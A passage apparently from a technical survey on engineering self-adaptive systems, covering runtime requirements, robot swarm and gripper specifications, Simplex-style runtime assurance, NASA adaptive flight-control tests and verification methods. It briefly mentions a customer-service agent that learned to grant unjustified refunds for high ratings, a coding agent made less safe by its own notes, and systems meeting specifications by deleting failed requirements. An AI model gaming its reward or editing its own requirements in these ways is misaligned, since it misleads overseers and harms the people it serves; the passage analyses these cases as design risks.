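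Sawyer and colleagues recommend keeping requirements in memory when engineers can describe some possible futures but know that the list is incomplete. If engineers can list every situation a system may encounter, they can write an ordinary rule for each. If they can't imagine the situations at all, Sawyer and colleagues don't expect any kind of self-adaptation to cope.

The proposal includes operations to add, delete and replace requirements while the system runs. These are risky because a system could comply with its specification by deleting the requirements it fails to meet. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings shows how a system might learn to favour such deletions without any fault in its code. It would be safer to let the system read the requirements that must always hold but not edit them. *Requirements-Aware Systems* is a research agenda and reports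 no trials that could settle how much editing is safe.

### Assumptions about the environment

A specification also depends on facts about the world that its writers may not think to mention. In their roadmap, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that was required never to hit a wall. Engineers gave the specification to a synthesiser, a program that builds a controller automatically. The synthesiser found that no controller could meet this requirement, because a wall might move and hit the robot. The engineers fixed the problem by adding the assumption that walls don't move, which a human driver would not have needed to be told.

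A specification with assumptions has the logical form A → G, where A stands for the assumptions and G for what the system guarantees. This statement is true whenever A is false. If A includes the assumption that partitions stay in place, a robot that drives into a partition somebody has moved has still met its specification. Engineers therefore need to monitor the assumptions as well as the robot's behaviour.

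Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. The robot can compare its laser readings with its map to check whether a wall has moved. The speed rule assumes that the robot detects every person within 2 m, including kneeling packers. The robot cannot check this alone because it has no record of the people it missed, so it would need a separate source of data, such as a ceiling camera.

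Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo, in *Towards Requirements Aware Systems*, describe a method called REAssuRE that represents design-time assumptions explicitly, so that the system can respond when one proves false. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses how to repair the specification itself, given a record of events that broke its assumptions. GR(1) is a restricted kind of temporal logic from which a synthesiser can build controllers efficiently. The paper's simplest method deletes as few formulas as possible, but deletion can lose more than necessary. Suppose a delivery robot's specification assumes that the loading door is always open, and one day the door is shut. If engineers delete the assumption, the synthesiser has to allow for a door that never opens again, so no controller it builds can guarantee any deliveries. If they weaken the assumption to "the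 door is open again and again", a controller can still guarantee that the robot will eventually deliver.

The paper selects the strongest specification that fits what happened. This keeps as much of the original guarantee as possible, but it may not be what people want. For example, warehouse staff might prefer keeping one guarantee about safety to keeping two about speed. The paper also uses strength to evaluate its results, and acknowledges that this gives only a limited indication of their value in wider use.

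### The Bristol cloakroom swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-stage process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, adapted from AMLAS, a process for machine-learned components. The paper includes requirements for a swarm of robots that stores and returns jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 people.

In the first stage, scoping, engineers identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking an important path, and describe the room and the robots without yet choosing how the robots will coordinate. They then turn the hazards into measurable requirements, which they check through expert review and simulation. In the third stage, data management, they decide what the tests must cover and how to score them. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.

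Next, the engineers design rules for individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour. They can do this by hand, by imitating nature or through artificial evolution. In the fifth stage they verify the result with methods that suit each requirement, such as physical or simulated trials for a faulty wheel and a probabilistic model for how long robots stand still. Finally, they install the behaviour in real robots, record the differences they expect between tests and daily use, and try out the swarm where they can shut it down safely. Each stage adds to the safety argument, and the engineers can return to an earlier stage if they find problems.

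In a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision (above 0.5 m/s). At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary (unmoved for more than 10 seconds) outside the delivery site. Robots must travel at less than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee and less than 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker.

Other requirements limit how much faults may degrade the swarm. If half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. The same limit applies if 10% of the robots lose all communication. None of these requirements specifies the robots' coordination rules, so they would still apply if an update replaced those rules.

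Abeywickrama and colleagues based the numbers on the hazards, the available measurements and what was realistic for the robots. A safety engineer reviewed them, and the team tested all but one in a simulation of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory. They do not derive the limits from data on injuries or evacuations, so the numbers may reflect what the robots can do more than what the public can safely tolerate. The room is also small for testing these limits. Anyone standing in the middle is within 3 m of every point, so the 0.25 m/s limit would apply everywhere and the robots would never have to slow down as they approached.

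One of the fault limits is too small to test directly. High-impact collisions must increase by less than 0.1% when 10% of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally had one such collision every two days, a 0.1% increase would be one extra collision in 2,000 days. Engineers can check a separate requirement, which allows fewer than two high-impact collisions in a day with faults.

The table shows what happens to some of the requirements if a swarm of 20 robots grows to 40 in the same 16 m² room.

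| Requirement | 20 robots | 40 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one high-impact collision a day | None allowed among 190 possible pairs of robots | None allowed among 780 possible pairs |
| Fewer than 10% stationary outside the delivery site | At most 1 robot | At most 3 robots |
| Less than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee | Applies to each robot | Unchanged |
| Robots come within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds | At most 9 approaches, or 0.45 per robot | At most 9 approaches, or about 0.23 per robot |
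| A trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots | One person is enough | At least two people |
| Must work with up to 4 robots and boxes per m² | 2.5 per m² with 20 boxes | 5 per m² with 40 boxes, which is outside the range |

The speed limit suits a swarm of any size. The collision limit still protects the public, but it is much harder to meet with the larger swarm, which will have about four times as many collisions if each pair of robots collides as often as before.

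The 10% limit is too strict for small swarms and too loose for large ones. In a swarm of ten, a single robot that pauses for 11 seconds breaks the requirement. In a swarm of 40, three robots may stand still, even if all three are in the same doorway. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), a later paper on the cloakroom, instead sets limits for specific places, which make sense for any number of robots. No robot may ever enter a red zone at a fire exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone around it.

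The limit on approaches to people may not suit the events the swarm is meant for. Nine approaches in 1,000 seconds is about 32 an hour. If each returned jacket counts as one approach, returning 10,000 jackets would take more than 300 hours. The requirement could still work if it excluded handovers, or if a counter kept people 2 m from the robots.

The requirement that the team did not simulate is that the swarm shall operate only where people carry devices that send their locations to the robots. This is an assumption about the environment, and the limits on speed near people depend on the location data. A guest might easily leave the device in the pocket of a coat they had just handed in. The robots could still detect the guest as an obstacle, but they might slow down near the coat instead of the guest.

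### A gripper whose material changes

*Soft Gripping* (Abeywickrama, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives an example specification for a robot gripper that handles groceries. The gripper has two soft fingers that curl when a pump inflates them. The fingers are 70% new silicone and 30% recycled granules, and wear in this material can affect how well they grip.

Some of the requirements concern the groceries. The gripper must hold an item for at least 10 seconds, 95% of the time. It may press on an egg with no more than 2 newtons, and on a strawberry with no more than 1 newton while its fingertips move no more than 1 mm. Others concern the gripper itself, such as an air pressure of 3 to 4 psi in the fingers. If the silicone stiffened with age, a controller might need more than 4 psi to curl the fingers as far as before. The pressure requirement would then forbid an adjustment that might be needed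 to hold the groceries. It could still be useful as a warning, because a rise from 3 to 4 psi for the same job would show that the gripper had changed.

The cloakroom requirements compare a faulty swarm with a healthy one, whereas the gripper specification compares the gripper's performance with its own earlier performance. Drops and damage to items may each increase by no more than 5% over 100 hours of operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues don't state whether this means 5% of the original rate or 5 percentage points. A new gripper that drops 1% of items and wears as fast as the requirement allows will just meet the 95% requirement when its drop rate reaches 5%. If the limit is relative, the rate grows by a factor of 1.05 every 100 hours and reaches 5% after about 3,300 hours. If the limit is in percentage points, the rate reaches 5% after 80 hours.

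Under either reading, a limit on the speed of decline is not enough, because a gripper could get slightly worse every 100 hours until it dropped everything. The 95% requirement prevents this by setting a minimum. The relative limit would also be hard to check, since telling a 1% drop rate from a 1.05% one would take hundreds of thousands of test grips.

The force limits in the specification come from published experiments, the air flow from a commercial pump and the 95% from convention. Other requirements have no numbers, such as the requirement that the gripper shall be environmentally sustainable. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that recycled fingers could be a form of greenwashing if they wear out sooner and waste more food. They also show how to make some vague requirements checkable. For example, they replace "The fingers shall curve when inflated" with a requirement that the fingers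 stay within 2% of a curve with a radius of 10 cm.

### Incomplete specifications and new versions

Adding detail doesn't always solve incompleteness. The roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues describes an infusion pump for which an omission in the specification caused a check to raise a false alarm. Engineers removed the alarm only by making the specification "much more complex". An alternative is a partial model, which marks the incomplete parts. An analysis can then show that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer depends on something nobody has decided yet.

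Engineers also revise specifications during a system's life, and comparing the text of two versions can be misleading. Suppose the cloakroom's speed rule changes from "less than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee" to "less than 0.2 m/s within 2 m". The new rule allows a robot to pass 2.5 m from an attendee at 0.4 m/s, which the old one prohibited, even though both numbers are smaller. A requirement's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If engineers redefine "stationary" as 100 seconds without movement instead of 10, the 10% rule will permit far more blocking.

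The roadmap therefore calls for comparing versions of a specification by meaning. If B₁ is the set of behaviours that the old version permits and B₂ the set that the new one permits, a useful comparison would give examples from B₂ \ B₁, the newly permitted behaviours, and from B₁ \ B₂, the newly prohibited ones. Engineers need to judge whether the newly permitted behaviours are safe, and they can use the newly prohibited ones to find where the existing system may no longer comply. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that a specification may need to change because people have lost trust in a system, even if the system is safe.

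New tools make it easier for people other than engineers to change requirements. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) suggests that language models could add users' preferences to a system's requirements while the system runs. Fahim and Ferrari (2026) built a system, described in *ReqEvolve*, that turns an ordinary user's request into a working function. It clarifies the request, breaks it down into specifications, generates tests and code, and adds the result to the running program before a developer has verified it. They describe their results as initial evidence that the approach is viable. However, the system bases both the tests and the code on one interpretation of the request. If that interpretation is wrong, as the chemical plant programmers' interpretation of "controlled variables" was, the code could pass every test and still not do what the user wanted.

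How freely people may change a requirement should depend on what it protects. Sawyer and colleagues want users to take part in trade-offs, as when members of a household disagree about comfort and heating costs. That is reasonable for requirements that may vary within bounds. An event organiser might choose how many cloakroom robots to use, within a tested range, but should not be able to raise the speed limit near guests because the queue is long. What a requirement protects should also determine who may fill in numbers that the engineers have left open. One of the invariants in Mary's home is that the system shall raise an alarm if it detects no activity for a number of hours "to be determined", and whoever sets that number decides how long she could lie on the floor before help comes.

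## Designing systems that limit what adaptation can do

Engineers who cannot predict what a system will learn can still limit what it does. They surround the part that changes with a fixed, verified part that blocks or corrects actions that would cross a safety limit. The warehouse robot's shortcut behind the packing tables would worry an assessor less if something outside the learning software kept the robot slow near people.

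### Where checks fit in the adaptation loop

Software engineers often describe a self-adaptive system as a loop in which the system monitors, analyses, plans and executes. The warehouse robot monitors its trips by recording how long each takes. It analyses the records and finds that aisle A has become slower than aisle B. It plans a change, such as a higher routing weight for aisle A on its map, and executes the plan by installing the new weight. The four steps share a store of knowledge, here the map and the trip records.

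Engineers can put checks at several points in this loop. After monitoring, software can reject impossible data, such as a position that jumps 30 m in a tenth of a second, before the robot learns from it. After planning, it can compare the proposed change with fixed limits or try it in simulation. After execution, it can examine each action before the changed robot takes it. A check on a plan can be slow and thorough, because the robot can keep using its old settings in the meantime. Checking an action has to take only a fraction of a second, but it can catch a dangerous action that results from a plan that seemed safe.

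The loop must not be able to edit these checks, for the same reason that a system should not edit the requirements that must always hold.

### Runtime assurance and the braking robot

Checking actions in this way is the basis of runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the system crosses a safety limit. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the original version, the Simplex architecture, for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a safe controller that might only stop the machine, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority.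 The learned controller can propose any action, but its proposals reach the motors only while the monitor leaves it in control.

The switching rule is the hard part, because the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe its recoverable region. If the fallback simply brakes, a robot moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It also travels some distance before the next check. With a time Δt between checks, the clear path it needs is

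d = vΔt + v²/(2a)

A robot with a top speed of 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s², and whose monitor checks the path every 0.1 seconds, can travel 1 m between checks and 10 m while braking, so it needs 11 m to stop. The monitor therefore applies the brakes whenever it detects less than 11 m of clear path. Developers can retrain the learned controller every night without changing this distance, because it depends only on the top speed, the braking rate and the time between checks.

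The 11 m figure depends on the brakes. If wear halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs 1 + 20 = 21 m to stop. A monitor that still uses 11 m may start braking with only 10 m left, and the robot will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though the monitor switched when its specification required and the fallback braked as hard as it could. The protection the monitor provides therefore depends on how accurately it models the part that changes. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues point out in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context, which here includes the brakes of a new robot.

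Engineers could require 21 m from the start, but then new robots would brake far too early. They could limit the speed of worn robots, which can still stop within 11 m at up to about 7.2 m/s. Or the robot could measure its deceleration each time it stops and recalculate the distance. This would make the guard adaptive too. A week of stops on a dry floor would give a distance too short for a wet floor, so the calculation should use a pessimistic estimate and limit how far good measurements can shorten the distance.

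Few systems have such a simple formula. Phan and colleagues list other ways to find the switching point. Engineers can shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the system could move in one time step, simulate the proposed action one step ahead, or calculate every state the system could reach in that step. The last method suits systems with uncertain behaviour, but the computer must finish the calculation before the next check.

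### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this architecture into requirements. ASTM, a standards organisation, approved the first version in 2017. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any component that its developers did not build to accepted aviation standards such as DO-178C. This may be a neural network or an ordinary car part. The monitor, the switch and the fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands.

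The standard separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the braking robot, the limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 11 m. Designers must account for all the time between a sensor reading and a completed recovery. If sensing and applying the brakes took another 0.2 seconds, the robot would travel 2 m further and the threshold would have to be 13 m.

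Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. This coverage is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

where each M is the set of conditions one monitor can handle and each R is the same for one recovery function. If a drone's only monitor needs daylight and its only emergency landing routine works in winds up to 12 m/s, the drone has protection only in daylight and in winds up to 12 m/s. The standard allows designers to use runtime assurance only inside its coverage.

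For systems with evolving functionality, the most important feature is that developers can upgrade the complex function after the first certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is possible because the approval depends on the monitor and the recovery function. The case for approval would be weaker if the aircraft itself changed, since designers calculate the coverage from what the recovery function can do with that aircraft. The standard allows limits that the system recalculates in flight, but warns that they may be imprecise and need a margin. It also says that designers should not use runtime assurance to excuse a poor complex function.

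### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex, the untrusted controller stayed off after a handover until someone turned it on again. A delivery robot that worked this way might spend most of a day in its fallback after one mistake. Phan and colleagues designed a version that returns control automatically and retrains the learned controller only while the fallback is in control. During that time, software calculates what the learned controller would have done and simulates the result one step ahead. It penalises actions that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region and adjusts the controller's parameters.

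The rule for returning control to the learned controller has to be stricter than the rule for taking it away, or control will keep switching between it and the fallback. ASTM calls this "chattering" and tells designers to prevent it. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, a rover travelling at its top speed of 0.8 m/s switched to the fallback if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

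The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated trips, which gave the software time for about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller without its guard from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it had proposed an unrecoverable action on 100 trips and reached its target on 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action on 8 trips and reached its target on 970. The improvement was uneven, and after 20,000 updates more trips ran out of time than before retraining. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so the rover may partly have learned one particular course. The guard has to stay on after retraining because the controller still sometimes proposed unrecoverable actions.

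### Shields that correct single actions

An action filter, or shield, corrects one action at a time instead of handing over control. If the warehouse robot proposes to pass a packer at 1 m/s, a shield can lower the speed to the permitted 0.3 m/s and leave the steering alone. Many shields choose the safe action that is closest to the proposed one:

minimise |u − u*|², where u must keep the next state safe

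Here u* is the proposed action and u is the action the robot takes. Phan and colleagues also describe shields that a program builds from a temporal-logic specification. These shields need a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must first divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into steps.

A shield can hide that a controller has not learned to avoid unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pendulum. In one version, a shield replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the controller was trained on the replacement. Without the shield, these controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, because their training had not penalised such proposals. In the other version, the software did penalise them, and none of the 1,000 runs contained one. A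 robot's clean safety record with a shield therefore does not justify removing the shield.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes a method between correcting and switching, which blends the two controllers' outputs using weights that change as the system runs. Blending can make handovers smoother, but a mixture of two safe actions may be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, averaging their outputs would steer the vehicle straight into it.

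### Limits on parameters and NASA's F-15 flights

Engineers can also limit the adaptation itself by setting a maximum size for each parameter and a maximum change per second. A maximum gain of 5 would keep the balancing robot's controller well below the gain of about 15.7 at which a delay of 0.1 seconds makes it oscillate. But a robot that tips fast enough to need a gain of 6 would fall over. The limits have to be high enough for the changes that the system is supposed to handle.

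*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes NASA's 2006 tests of such limits on a heavily modified F-15. A neural network added corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands of a fixed controller. Only the network's weights could change, and each had a maximum size. The network also ignored errors inside a "dead zone" so that it would not keep adapting to trivial ones. Engineers set the zone at 120% of the errors they saw in simulations of moderately aggressive manoeuvres.

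The network's commands then went through a "floating limiter", which Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Commands could move freely inside a narrow window, and the window slowly followed them. The network could therefore make small, fast corrections, or a large, slow one to rebalance a damaged aircraft. A large, fast command ran into the edge of the window. If it stayed there, or if a command crossed a fixed outer limit, the research system switched off.

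Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while software froze the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With this failure, moving the stick forward or back produced more roll than pitch. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response but did not consistently improve the pilots' ratings. With adaptation on, one pilot's corrections set off a side-to-side oscillation in two of the three failure settings. That pilot rated the aircraft's sideways handling 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, after giving overall ratings of 4 and 3 for the same task without adaptation.

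Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch commands. According to their model of the aircraft, a weight in the roll network could have cancelled this effect by moving from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. That weight hardly moved, because even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much. A smaller dead zone might have fixed this, but would have made the network more sensitive to small errors.

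The pilots were adapting as well. One gave the failed aircraft ratings of 6 and 5 on a first flight without the network, and 3 and 3 on a later one. The pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to compensate, which left less for the network to improve. With only two pilots, it is hard to separate their learning from the network's. In summary slides, Bosworth reports that the weights generally moved in the right direction and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

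The F-15 team also wanted a guard against overloading the airframe. Their model predicted 45 loads on parts of the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. So they flew only manoeuvres for which the model predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit, but measured up to 84% of the limit on the ailerons. They later adjusted the model's limits to fit the flight data. Bomben and colleagues point out that if the model had been on board, these adjustments would have meant changing the flight software and retesting it. Engineers would also have to change and retest the braking robot's software if its guard had to be changed whenever its brakes wore down.

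### Simpler adaptation on the F/A-18

In 2011 NASA made ten research flights with simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18, according to Miller's *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (2014). Software monitored the flight envelope, and the aircraft kept its production control laws. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, compares three designs. The simplest effectively had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. Another used the same parameters but damped their movement and slowed learning during large motions. The most complex added a parameter in each axis to counter disturbances.

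The team tested all three at 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no unexpected combination of control surface positions could overload the structure and the pilot had room to recover. The designers also wanted the controllers to "do no harm", meaning that adaptation should not make a healthy aircraft noticeably worse to fly.

All three designs helped the aircraft follow the intended motion after a simulated loss of pitch or roll damping. The simplest gave modest improvements and had no significant side effects. The most complex failed the "do no harm" requirement because it received a rating of 5 on a healthy aircraft for quickly lining up a target. The pilot's stick movements and the extra parameter had interfered with each other.

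The design with damped learning caused a severe roll oscillation in formation flight. Its roll parameter had already reached the right value to cancel the simulated failure. Then the wake of the aircraft in front pushed steadily on one wing, and the learning rule responded as if the aircraft had changed. Within seconds the parameter had reached the same size with the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure. A limit on the parameter's size would not have prevented this, because the wrong value was no larger than the right one. A rate limit might have slowed the change. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering out steady errors before the controller learns from them.

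The same design had a milder problem in another test. The aircraft followed the intended pitch motion about as well as a healthy one, but the pilot gave it a worse rating, 5 instead of 2, because of unwanted movements. A monitor that measured only how closely the aircraft followed that motion would have reported a successful repair.

Miller reports that these controllers achieved improvements similar to the F-15's with a much simpler design. In 2013 NASA used the F/A-18 to test an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. It raised or lowered a gain and returned to the baseline design when it had nothing to correct. The controller met its objectives, but when a pilot steered forcefully to follow the path more closely, it treated the movements as unwanted vibration and lowered the gain.

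### Going back to an earlier version

If limits fail, engineers can roll the system back to an earlier version. The simplest kind of rollback switches the adaptation off and returns to fixed settings. The F-15's limiter did this automatically, and the pilot of the X-15-3 was supposed to do it by hand.

The earlier copy has to include everything that changed. For the coding agent that became less safe through its own notes, the copy has to include its memory as well as its model. Rollback also does not undo what a system has already done, such as paying unjustified refunds.

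The old version also has to suit the system as it is now. If an adaptive controller has raised the balancing robot's gain to make up for worn motors, restoring the factory gain could leave the robot unable to recover from a push. Rolling back a faulty software release on an unchanged machine is safer than rolling back a controller that has been compensating for wear.

Switching to an old version can be dangerous even when that version is suitable. ASTM requires designers to ensure that switching causes no harmful jolts. The F-15 team did not test larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to the baseline aircraft could have caused too large a jolt. The team also flew in a wider formation than usual in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

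### What guards cost and what they miss

Guards reduce performance when they step in too early. A robot that always assumes worn brakes will slow down in aisles where it could safely go faster. ASTM expects designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, but every margin they remove also leaves less room for error. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to limit this loss of performance in mobile robots. The system has several verified fallback controllers and calculates at run time where each can safely take over in the current conditions. The learned controller therefore has more room than it would if one safe region had to cover all conditions. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, including when the learned controller had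 been trained by imitation. For the braking robot, such a method could use different distances for wet and dry floors, but someone would still have to update it when the brakes wore down.

A guard must also detect the danger. If the robot's vision software misses a kneeling packer, a second copy of the same software probably will too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or sensors that are less likely to fail together. In its design, the learned and safety components work together on perception, whereas older versions of Simplex usually only switch between controllers.

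Some tasks have no fully safe fallback. An insulin pump cannot take back a dose, so the most a guard can do is switch it off. Phan and colleagues simulated this with a deliberately undertrained controller. The guard intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. But it protected the patient only from low blood sugar, because switching the pump off cannot stop blood sugar from rising too high, and leaving it off makes the rise worse. A cloakroom robot that stops in front of a fire exit has a similar problem. ASTM's standard allows several recovery functions with an order of priority, so the robot could clear the exit first and then stop. When no acceptable fallback exists, engineers can sometimes restrict operation to conditions where one does, as the F/A-18 team did by flying at 25,000 feet.

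Many goals are also hard to express as a boundary. Suppose a robot has enough charge to travel 500 m, its next shelf is 300 m away and the charger is another 250 m beyond that. The robot can avoid every obstacle and still run out of power 50 m short of the charger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this kind of failure by checking whether a command leaves the rest of the mission possible, including the remaining checkpoints and budget. The robot's guard could do the same by refusing any trip that would leave too little charge to reach the charger. A delivery deadline can also become a boundary if the guard compares the time left with the shortest possible trip time.

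This works only if engineers can measure progress towards the goal. Guards on individual robots, such as speed limits, would not stop a swarm from jamming, because a stationary robot does not break them. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds for good ratings is even harder to guard, because its job was to treat each request fairly. A limit of £50 per refund would reduce the losses, but the agent could still approve any number of unjustified £40 refunds.

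## Verifying adaptive behaviour before release and after each change

A speed limiter can keep a warehouse robot slow near people, but it doesn't show whether the robot will finish its deliveries or keep clear of a fire exit. To answer such questions about a system that changes, engineers can verify every behaviour its limits permit, each new version as it appears, or the current settings while the system works. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that some researchers consider complete proof at design time intractable for complex, highly automated systems and want verification at run time as well. But engineers can settle some questions before release if they know how far the system can change.

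### Proving something about every permitted behaviour

The balancing robot's tilt x follows x′ = (a − k)x, where a describes how fast the robot tips and k is the gain that its controller adjusts. Suppose the engineers know that a is at most 2, and a limiter keeps k between 3 and 10. Then a − k is always −1 or less, so if time is in seconds, the tilt shrinks by at least 63% every second. This one proof covers every gain the robot can learn within those limits, however often the gain changes.

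Most machines need more work than this. The model leaves out the motors' delay, which engineers would have to include to check the upper limit on the gain. A machine with several linked motions can also be stable at each of two settings but unstable when it switches rapidly between them, so engineers have to verify the rule that changes its settings as well as the settings themselves.

Engineers may also want to know how often a system succeeds. They can model it as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use the example of a fruit-picking robot. The robot moves into position and tries to pick a fruit. If the pick fails, it either repositions itself and tries again or gives up. Let p be the probability that it positions itself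 correctly, q the probability that a pick fails and r the probability that it tries again after a failed pick. The robot either succeeds at the first attempt or returns to the start, so its probability P of getting the fruit is

P = p(1 − q) + pqrP

and solving for P gives

P = p(1 − q)/(1 − pqr)

If p is 0.95 and q is 0.2, P is 0.76 for a robot that never retries and about 0.94 for one that always does. Engineers who let the robot learn when to retry can therefore show before release that its success rate will be at least 76%, whatever it learns about retrying, provided that learning does not change p or q. The 94% figure also assumes that a retry is as easy as the first attempt, which is false if a failed pick pushes the fruit behind a leaf.

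### The cloakroom swarm in models, simulations and trials

Programs called probabilistic model checkers calculate such probabilities for models with many more states. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* uses one of these programs, PRISM, with simulations and physical trials to check the cloakroom swarm against some of its requirements. The main one is the fire-exit rule, which allows no robots in the red zone and at most one in the amber zone.

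The researchers gave each robot six possible states. Three are searching for a carrier (a platform for moving the guests' belongings), picking one up and dropping one off. The other three are avoiding an obstacle during each of these activities. The swarm model counts only how many robots are in each state, which keeps it small. Five robots have 7,776 possible combinations of states but only 252 possible sets of counts. For 20 robots, the numbers are about 3.7 quadrillion and 53,130.

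The data came from simulations of five robots and three carriers in a room 3.7 m square. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds in a simple simulator, where robots recognise every object perfectly. They ran another 10 trials in a detailed simulator, which has realistic physics and noise and uses the same control code as the real robots. They averaged the trials from each simulator, sorted the probabilities into five levels and built PRISM models with 200 time steps.

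The team checked about 55 properties, such as the chance that a robot would enter the red zone within a given time. A robot was in the red zone at 14 of the 200 steps in the model based on the simple simulator and at 46 in the model based on the detailed one. PRISM also produced a counterexample (a sequence of steps that breaks a requirement) in which a robot entered the red zone at step 11.

The checks exposed other problems in the design. Robots in the simple simulator were avoiding obstacles more often than they were working, and could have kept avoiding one another indefinitely. The researchers plan to prevent this with random time limits on avoidance. The simulator also lacked a separate drop-off state, which the designers added after feedback from the verification engineers.

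Finally, the team ran five trials with five real robots and tracked them with external cameras. The table gives the average times in a 200-second trial.

| Situation | Detailed simulation (10 trials) | Real robots (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The swarm violated the fire-exit requirement in both simulators and in the physical trials, which is unsurprising because the robots wandered at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. With five robots scattered at random, at least one would be in it about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds in 200. The result for the real robots was fairly close to that figure, even though they started on the opposite side of the room. The researchers suggest marking the exit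 with a Bluetooth beacon and designing the robots to stay away from it.

Because the methods agree, the violation is unlikely to come from a flaw in one simulator, which helps a developer justify the cost of a redesign. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that engineers should not rely on a single verification method for autonomous systems. But the PRISM results add less independent support than they seem to, because the researchers built the models from averages of the simulation data. The models would repeat any error in the simulations, and averaging can hide rare events.

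The methods also gave different estimates of the size of the problem. More than one robot was in the amber zone at once for four times as long in reality as in the detailed simulation. If the requirement had allowed up to 20 seconds of this per trial, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed.

Five trials are enough to show that the swarm breaks a "never" rule, but they would be weak evidence that a redesigned swarm obeys it. A swarm that entered the red zone in 30% of trials would still have a 17% chance of completing five trials without entering it. The cameras could also miss a violation because carriers blocked their view of the robots underneath. Position data were available only 79% to 90% of the time, with gaps of up to 22.8 seconds.

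All the trials used five robots, so they provide little evidence about how a swarm behaves as it grows. An engineer can't verify a swarm of 20 just by changing the number of robots in the model, since robots in a crowded room have to avoid one another more often and the probabilities change too. The engineer would need new simulations across the whole range of permitted swarm sizes.

### Re-checking only what a change affects

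Developers who retrain the warehouse robot's vision software can avoid testing its brakes again if they record what each proof assumes about the other components. Suppose the proof that the robot slows down in time assumes that the vision software detects every person by the time they are 3 m away. If the retrained software still does so, the proof still holds. If it now detects some people only at 2.5 m, the developers have to redo the proof. They also need to look for assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the new vision software might use more of a shared processor and delay the command to brake.

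Mousavi and colleagues' long-term vision is an online store of verified components for autonomous systems, which would handle much of this verification. Each component would come with models, a list of properties and the evidence for them, and automated tools would verify updates.

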